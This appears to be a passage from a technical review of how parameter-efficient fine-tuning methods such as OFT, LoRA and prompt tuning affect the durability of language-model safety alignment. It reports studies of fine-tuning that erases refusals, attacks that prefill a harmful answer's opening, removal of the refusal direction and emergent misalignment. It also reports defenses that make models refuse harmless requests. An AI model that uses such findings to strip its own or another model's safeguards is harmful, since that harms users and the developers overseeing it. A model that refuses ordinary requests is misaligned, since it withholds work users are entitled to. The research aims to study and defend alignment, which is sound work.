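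*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) compared four parameter-efficient methods on harmless conversations, across 235 fine-tuned versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models. Two of the methods were LoRA and IA3, which multiplies some of a layer's internal signals by trainable factors. The other two, Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning, are prompt-based methods that leave all the weights unchanged and train artificial tokens that accompany the user's text.

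LoRA and IA3 slightly raised the median safety score, while the prompt-based methods tended to lower it. P-Tuning made the models less safe in all 11 categories of harmful request, and Prompt-Tuning did so in seven. The effect also depended heavily on the starting model. Llama's safety stayed relatively stable, Mistral's varied widely and Gemma's fell most consistently.

Fairness scores fell more generally. Taraghi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about social groups. Some questions gave too little information to answer, so the correct choice was "unknown". In a quarter of the models, accuracy on those questions dropped by 13 points or more. IA3 was the only method without a significant decline on any fairness measure.

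Taraghi and colleagues did not test OFT, but their results show that preserving the geometry of a model's weights is not enough to preserve its dispositions. Prompt-based training damaged safety the most, even though it changes no weights and so preserves every neuron's length, every angle between neurons and every singular value.

IA3 is closer to OFT because, in the matrices that produce attention keys and values, its scaling is equivalent to W₀D, which changes the neurons' lengths but keeps the angles between them. Its stability fits the idea that fixed angles protect behavior. But IA3 also trains very few parameters, and Taraghi and colleagues saw signs of a trade-off between safety and usefulness in its models, so it may have preserved safety partly by learning less.

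### Borrowing from continual learning

Continual learning is the study of how to train a model on one task after another without it forgetting the earlier ones. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated safety as the earlier task. They trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 safety examples and then on mathematics, movie-review sentiment or programming, using LoRA at rank 8 throughout. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded after mathematics training, both when all the data was harmless and when one example in ten was harmful.

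| Method | How it tries to preserve safety | Harmless data (%) | One-tenth harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | No protection | 66.0 | 76.7 |
| EWC | Penalizes changes to weights that matter for safety | 44.8 | Not tested |
| LwF | Keeps hidden states on the new data close to the old model's | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| A-GEM | Removes the part of an update that conflicts with stored safety examples | 0.9 | 16.6 |
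| DER | Keeps outputs on stored safety examples close to the old model's | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Mathematics accuracy stayed between 20% and 25% throughout, so the protected models still learned. The penalty on weights (EWC) was the least effective of these defenses, even though it used the Fisher matrix to estimate which weights mattered for safety. Methods that compared the model's outputs or hidden states with those of the original model did much better.

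A-GEM, a form of subspace projection, worked almost perfectly on harmless data but less well when some examples directly opposed the safety training. The LwF figures may be unreliable, because the results for harmless and partly harmful data are identical on both mathematics and sentiment, which suggests a copying error. When one in five examples was harmful, 55.6% of harmful requests succeeded with LwF, compared with 3.5% with DER.

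DER's protection also made the model refuse more harmless requests. After training on the partly harmful mathematics data, it refused 14.4% of those that resembled harmful ones, compared with 1.3% with ordinary LoRA.

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) compared two ways such defenses can use stored examples. The model can be trained on correct responses, including refusals, or trained to match the original model's output scores. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three tasks in a row with LoRA. On Mistral, training on the responses reduced harmful compliance to 51.1 points below the original model's rate but raised refusals of harmless requests by 53.4 points. Matching the original scores changed the two rates by only 5.4 and 5.1 points. Matching therefore preserves the model's existing safety, while training on refusals can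 make the model safer but less useful.

They also tracked the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Training on the responses rotated this direction further than matching did, yet left the model less likely to comply with harmful requests. Llama largely continued to refuse even after they removed the direction from its activations. An intact refusal direction is therefore an unreliable sign of safe behavior, and intact angles between neurons may be too.

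### Safety around the alignment update

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from RoPO's, defined an alignment direction by subtracting a base model's weights from those of its aligned version. They moved the aligned model's weights along this direction and along the direction of harmful fine-tuning, and measured how far they could go before safety failed. Llama 2 tolerated a change 13 times as large along the alignment direction as along the harmful one. The ratio was about 44 for Qwen 2 and about 67 for Gemma 2. The two directions were almost perpendicular, so they describe safety as a narrow basin with steep sides.

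In a space with billions of dimensions, nearly any two directions are almost perpendicular. Random directions had an average cosine of 0.0085 with the alignment direction, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which moderate changes along random directions left safety intact. The measurements therefore show that safety falls steeply along particular directions, such as the one that harmful training takes, not that perpendicular changes are generally dangerous.

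The AsFT defense penalizes the part of each update that is perpendicular to the alignment direction. It was tested on four aligned models trained with LoRA to classify news stories, using data in which one example in ten was harmful. Unsafe answers fell from 43.1% to 7.6% on average, and classification accuracy hardly changed.

It is unclear whether the penalty reduces harm because of the alignment direction. If that is a single direction among millions, almost all of any update is perpendicular to it, and the penalty works much like a penalty on the size of the whole update. The printed formula can also be read as projecting onto all the directions that the alignment matrix spans, which would leave nothing to penalize if the matrix were square and had full rank. Yang and colleagues found that penalizing only the part of the update along the alignment direction did not reduce harm, but this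 would also be true if that part were tiny. A penalty of equal strength on the size of the whole update would have been a better control.

### Incompatible setups

The success rates in these studies can't be compared directly. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) points out that two prominent defenses, SafeLoRA and SaLoRA, were tested with different layers, ranks, learning rates, harmful questions and judges. The paper recommends choosing training settings by how well the model learns its new task, and then measuring safety.

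Their own experiments show how misleading the measurements can be. After learning to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model often answered safety questions with a single letter too. The judge, Llama Guard, labeled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. After mathematics training, Llama 3.1 8B scored as safer than the original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another.

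Harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two passes through the data and then declined, so a study that stopped early could report a larger loss of safety than one that trained for longer. SafeLoRA often improved safety, but the Llama models learned less with it. On science questions, the safest SafeLoRA version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.73%, compared with 74.07% for ordinary LoRA.

### What OFT's geometry would predict

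None of these studies tested OFT, but its geometry allows some predictions about emergent misalignment. They depend on which limit on fine-tuning favors a broad change of character over a narrow one. OFT at block size 32 trains about as few parameters as LoRA at rank 8, but without the limit on rank. If low rank is the cause, OFT should behave more like full fine-tuning and learn to write insecure code without the broad change. If the small number of parameters is the cause, OFT should behave more like low-rank LoRA. Householder reflection adaptation (HRA), which produces rotations of limited rank, could help distinguish the two.

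OFT also limits how strongly a single layer can express a persona. Let p be the persona direction in the layer's output, scaled to length 1. The output along p is

pᵀz = (Wp)ᵀx,

so the strongest possible response to an input of length 1 is ‖Wp‖. An exact rotation leaves this unchanged, because ‖RW₀p‖ = ‖W₀p‖. LoRA and full fine-tuning can increase it.

However, a rotation can change which inputs produce that response, as the 90-degree turn of the two-neuron layer did. OFT could therefore make ordinary prompts trigger a persona that only unusual prompts triggered before. The limit on strength would help only if emergent misalignment required a stronger response than the pretrained layer could already give.

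The same reasoning applies to refusals. OFT can't weaken a layer's strongest possible refusal signal, but it can rotate the layer so that harmful requests no longer trigger it. At moderate block sizes, OFT may still preserve refusals better than LoRA does, since it often preserved instruction following better in PEFT-Arena. Any such advantage would more likely come from small or well-placed rotations than from the fixed angles, which can be the same whether or not harmful requests trigger the refusal signal.

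## Whether constrained alignment is easier to reverse

No published experiment appears to have tested whether later training reverses a language model's alignment more easily when the model was aligned with OFT than with LoRA, full fine-tuning or a KL penalty. Such a test would apply OFT's constraint only during the alignment training. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, from October 2026, still lists OFT among methods that do not focus on safety.

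Mou and colleagues come closest to testing whether constrained alignment is easier to reverse. They trained refusals with LoRA and with full fine-tuning and found that LoRA did much less damage. But they compared jailbreak resistance and general ability and didn't test how long the refusals would survive further training. The tests of RoPO, the main method for training preferences by rotating weights, don't show this either. The remaining evidence is indirect, and most of it comes from models aligned without any constraint on the weights.

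### Three meanings of "shallow"

Researchers often call alignment shallow when it is easy to undo, but the word can refer to different properties. Alignment may change only the first few tokens of an answer, it may leave the weights close to those of the base model, or it may leave the model able to return to its old behavior when given the right trigger.

A model can seem safe even when its old behavior is easy to recover. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case. Suppose training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0, but the model would still write the rest with probability 1 if that token were already there. The probability of the whole answer is 0 × 1 = 0, so the model seems perfectly safe. The example implies nothing about how far the weights moved.

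OFT does not directly control any of the three properties. It treats all tokens alike, and only its constrained variant, COFT, caps the distance from the pretrained weights. Whether the old behavior remains available depends on how the rotation changes the model's outputs, and preserving the angles between neurons does not determine that change.

### The argument from preserved knowledge

There is a simple argument that alignment which preserves knowledge must be easy to reverse. The model keeps the ability behind its old behavior along with its knowledge. And if its knowledge survived, training can't have changed the model much, so another small change is enough to undo the alignment.

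The ability to produce harmful content largely remains after constrained alignment, but the same is true of nearly all alignment. When Qi and colleagues supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the standard aligned versions of Llama 2 and Gemma went from almost never producing harmful content to producing it more than half the time. Training that causes more forgetting doesn't necessarily remove the ability either. Mou and colleagues' fully fine-tuned Llama, for instance, probably did badly on MMLU at least partly because it refused harmless requests.

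Preserved knowledge is also poor evidence that the change was small. In PEFT-Arena, for example, OFT caused less forgetting than LoRA even though it changed the outputs more in the one matrix that was measured.

The claim that a small change is easy to undo needs more care, because there are two ways to undo one.

### Removing an update or training it away

A developer who knows the rotation R can remove it exactly by multiplying by its transpose, because Rᵀ(RW₀) = W₀. They can remove a known LoRA update by subtracting it, because (W₀ + AB) − AB = W₀. Both are equally easy to remove, and anyone who has the original weights can use those instead. But this doesn't show how much training it would take to restore the old behavior if the developer merged the update into the weights and released only the result.

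You can't tell from the merged matrix W alone which update produced it. Any orthogonal matrix R would have produced W from the starting matrix RᵀW, and any low-rank update BA would have produced it from W − BA. Someone without the original weights therefore has to retrain the model to reverse the alignment.

The distance back to the original weights equals the distance out, whatever the method, but the amount of training needed to cover it can differ. Suppose the log-odds of refusing equal kw, where w is a single weight and k is a constant. While the model still refuses nearly every time, plain gradient descent toward complying moves w by about ηk per step, where η is the learning rate. Covering the same distance then takes a tenth as many steps when k is 10 as when k is 1.

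Retraining can restore the old behavior by reaching any weights that produce it, and some of these may be much closer than the original weights. In the AsFT measurements by Yang and colleagues, Llama 2 stayed safe much further along its alignment direction than along the direction of harmful training.

The choice of fine-tuning data matters even when all of it is harmless. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned aligned models on equally large selections from one harmless dataset, then measured how well each model's safety withstood random changes to its weights. Qwen kept 62% of its original score after training on one selection and 83% after another, while Llama kept 72% and 88%. Both versions of each model started from the same weights, so their distance from the base model cannot explain the difference. The examples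 with the largest gradients did the most damage, and Bach and colleagues propose filtering them out as a defense.

The geometry of OFT suggests one reason its alignment might be harder to reverse with a low-rank update. If OFT turns every direction in a 4,096-dimensional layer by 10 degrees, and the layer's singular values are all equal, a rank-8 update can cancel at most 8/4,096 of the squared weight change, or 0.2%, whereas it can cancel another rank-8 update completely. But reversing alignment only requires restoring the earlier behavior, not the earlier weights. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's models learned to refuse from rank-1 updates, so a change in very few directions can evidently have a large effect on refusals.

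### Moving the weights further

How far alignment moves the weights may still affect how easily it is reversed, if the movement is along the right directions. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) aligned Llama 2 7B with DPO and calculated how each weight matrix had changed. They took the part of each change along its six leading directions, multiplied it by 1.25 and added it to the aligned weights. This moved the model further from its base version without more training. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded after different kinds of later fine-tuning.

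| Later fine-tuning | Ordinary alignment (%) | Extended alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11 | 0 |
| Harmless instructions, set A | 52 | 7 |
| Harmless instructions, set B | 32 | 9 |
| Harmful, type A | 84.3 | 42.3 |
| Harmful, type B | 63 | 9 |

The extended model could still learn. After mathematics training it scored 36.5%, compared with 37.1% for the ordinary one.

These results support part of the argument from preserved knowledge, since the smaller alignment update was easier to reverse. They also suggest a possible drawback to rewinding, the PEFT-Arena technique that shrinks a finished rotation and recovers general ability. If rotations behave like the updates that Perin and colleagues extended, rewinding an OFT-aligned model would restore some of its knowledge but make its refusals less durable. Perin and colleagues extended only six directions per matrix, so a developer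 could perhaps avoid this problem by strengthening those directions and shrinking the rest, but nobody seems to have tried this with rotations.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, proposed that language models tend to revert to their pretrained behavior, a property they call elasticity. Their theory treats a model as a program for compressing its training data, because predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. When a little new data disturbs the model, its compression of the alignment data changes faster than its compression of the pretraining data, roughly in proportion to

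(amount of pretraining data) / (amount of alignment data).

With 10,000 times as much pretraining data, the alignment would degrade 10,000 times as fast, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches more.

The theorem assumes that the model fits all its data jointly, but developers train in stages. It also does not include the weights, so its prediction is the same whether alignment is trained with OFT, LoRA or full fine-tuning.

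Ji and colleagues tested whether a model moves back to an earlier stage of fine-tuning more easily than it moves forward to a later one. They saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained them to imitate one another's answers. In all 27 comparisons, the training loss was lower when a later checkpoint imitated an earlier one than in the reverse case, though two differences were below 0.001. But the loss also depends on how predictable the imitated answers are, so it may have been lower only because the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable text.

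Ji and colleagues then gave models between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of alignment training before training them in the opposite direction. The models with more alignment training behaved better at first but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The researchers call this rebound, and they found it both when training for safety and when training models to write positive film reviews. It was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining, although the largest model they tested for this had only 7 billion parameters.

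Later experiments only partly agree. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, a different group from PEFT-Arena's, derived a formula for how supervised fine-tuning changes the probability p of an aligned answer. In a simplified case, the change per step is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (rebound + drive).

The drive depends on the new training data. The rebound depends on the model's own answers:

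rebound = −p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.

c⁺ is the sum of the squared probabilities of each possible next token among the aligned answers, and c⁻ is the same sum for the other answers. The sum is 1 if every answer continues with the same token and 0.1 if the answers are spread evenly over ten tokens. With p = 0.9 and c⁻ = 0.1, the rebound is −0.89 if the aligned answers are refusals that all use the same wording, but −0.08 if they are spread evenly over ten tokens.

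Uniform refusals should therefore be easier to reverse, and in the experiments they were. Starting from the same level of safety, models trained on refusals from a fixed template lost their safety faster than those trained on varied refusals, whether the later training was harmful or harmless. This could matter for the choice of constraint, because the ideal KL-penalized model only reweights its reference model's answers and so keeps whatever variety the refusals already had. Whether OFT produces varied or uniform refusals is unknown.

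The formula's prediction is less clear for heavily aligned models. The rebound grows with p, but the factor p(1 − p) shrinks toward zero as p approaches 1, so a model that almost always refuses would change slowly at first. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, models quickly returned to their starting behavior no matter how long the alignment training had lasted. These results confirm that reversal is easy, but they don't show that more alignment makes it easier.

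More alignment data may even help models stay safe when the later training is harmless. Perin and colleagues nearly tripled the amount, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded after mathematics training fell from 33% to 15% (or 11% in their main comparison). Guo and colleagues gave models either 256 or 10,000 safety examples before harmless fine-tuning. The larger set left the model safer in all four combinations of model and later data. In one of them, 59.6% of harmful requests succeeded instead of 85.7%. The two sets also differed in content, so the amount may not be the reason.

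These findings would be consistent if extra alignment protected against training that disturbs refusals by accident but not against training that directly opposes them. Nobody seems to have tested both kinds of training on a single set of models that differ in their amount of alignment.

### Alignment a few tokens deep

Qi and colleagues compared aligned and base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma on harmful answers and found that alignment had changed the next-token probabilities far more at the start of an answer than later on. The aligned models began about 96% of their responses to harmful requests with one or two stock refusal phrases. Even in the unaligned base Llama model, starting answers with a refusal phrase reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%.

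Harmful fine-tuning also changed the first tokens of an answer most. Llama 2's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within a few training steps. Limiting how much the first five tokens could change during fine-tuning prevented most of the damage, but a hostile user would have no reason to accept that limit.

A KL penalty may encourage this kind of shallowness. If the first token alone decided whether an answer was a refusal, all answers with the same first token would get the same reward. The ideal KL-penalized model would then change only the first token's probabilities. It would continue a compliant opening exactly as the reference model does. Real refusals don't depend on a single token, so this should be only a tendency in actual training.

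Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to switch to a refusal partway into a harmful answer, in order to make its alignment deeper. This reduced the success rate of attacks that supplied the first 5 to 40 tokens of the answer from 42–57% to 3–5%. The model also lost less safety when fine-tuned on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data still undid its safety training, though in several cases less completely than before.

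*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that suppressed harmful tokens further into the answer than standard DPO did. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its suppression score averaged 9.0, versus 3.3 for DPO. This made the models more robust to attacks that supply the opening of an answer, but harmless fine-tuning can remove that robustness, as it did for the Gemma 2 model in *Any-Depth Alignment*.

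Alignment that reaches further into the answer can therefore still be easy to train away. No one seems to have measured whether OFT, LoRA and full fine-tuning produce alignment of different depths.

### What later training leaves behind

Alignment can also persist inside a model after its behavior has changed. Guo and colleagues looked for it in a Llama model that had stopped refusing after harmless fine-tuning. They converted each layer's activations into token scores and found that the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers. The scores for compliant words rose earlier and higher, so the model complied.

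Two other results from Guo and colleagues are less informative than they look. Starting the fine-tuned models' answers with an apology reduced harmful answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the safety training survived, but Qi and colleagues got a similar reduction in a base model with no safety training. Copying the aligned model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model restored 97% of its preference for refusing. This was almost bound to happen, because a model calculates its next token directly from those activations.

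In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the losses of aligned chat models on individual examples before and after harmless fine-tuning. For harmful content, the correlation was at least 0.99 after LoRA and between 0.85 and 0.99 after full fine-tuning. For other kinds of text, it ranged from −0.47 to 0.86. They conclude that fine-tuning moves safety behavior to less influential parts of the weights without erasing it. They report that their restoration method, which raises the loss on harmful content while limiting any rise in loss on useful tasks, substantially reduces harmful responses.

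A high correlation doesn't show that refusals survived, though. If a model's losses on three harmful answers fell from 8, 9 and 10 to 2, 3 and 4, the correlation between the old and new losses would be 1, even though all three answers had become far more likely. In the Llama model whose averages Bach and colleagues report, the loss on harmful content fell only from 8.54 to 8.09, which is better evidence that its safety was mostly intact.

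Relearning speed is a more direct test. Huang and colleagues aligned models for different lengths of time, reversed the alignment until all the models scored about the same as they had at the start, and then aligned them again. The models that had first been aligned for longer relearned faster, so the earlier training still had some effect that the scores didn't measure. Similarly, models that had become broadly misaligned and then been realigned soon became misaligned again when the harmful training resumed.

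Misalignment is also easy to reverse. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train models on narrow sets of harmful answers, each combining one of three subjects (medicine, finance or sport) with one of four tasks, such as giving advice or summarizing. The models became misaligned well beyond their training data, especially on requests for the same task. They then trained each model on good answers from a single combination of subject and task. Most combinations reduced misalignment on a broad set of prompts almost to zero, even when neither the subject nor the task matched the harmful data.

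These models had been aligned before they were misaligned, so the good answers may have worked quickly because they revived an earlier disposition. This fits both elasticity and the relearning results. It also suggests that a new disposition, good or bad, is easy to reverse when it goes against much longer earlier training.

Askin and colleagues found rapid reversal with LoRA, and Huang and colleagues found it when training could change every weight. So dispositions can be fragile even without LoRA's low-rank constraint. The two studies differ too much in data and tests to show which method's dispositions are easier to reverse.

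### Fewer reasons to retrain

Preserving knowledge could also make alignment last longer in practice. If safety training leaves a model worse at following instructions or quick to refuse harmless requests, users have a reason to fine-tune it, and even harmless fine-tuning can remove its refusals of harmful requests. Users have less reason to retrain a model broadly if it keeps its abilities, and those who only want to add a narrow skill may be able to use gentler training.

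Mou and colleagues' results show that such repairs might undo safety gains. When they added general examples to Llama's full fine-tuning, its MMLU score recovered but most of the safety gain disappeared, whereas LoRA needed no such repair. But the general examples were part of the safety training, so a user who added them afterwards might see a different result.

This argument is about what users would do, and none of these studies measured how often people retrain models or why. It also doesn't apply to someone who is trying to remove the refusals.
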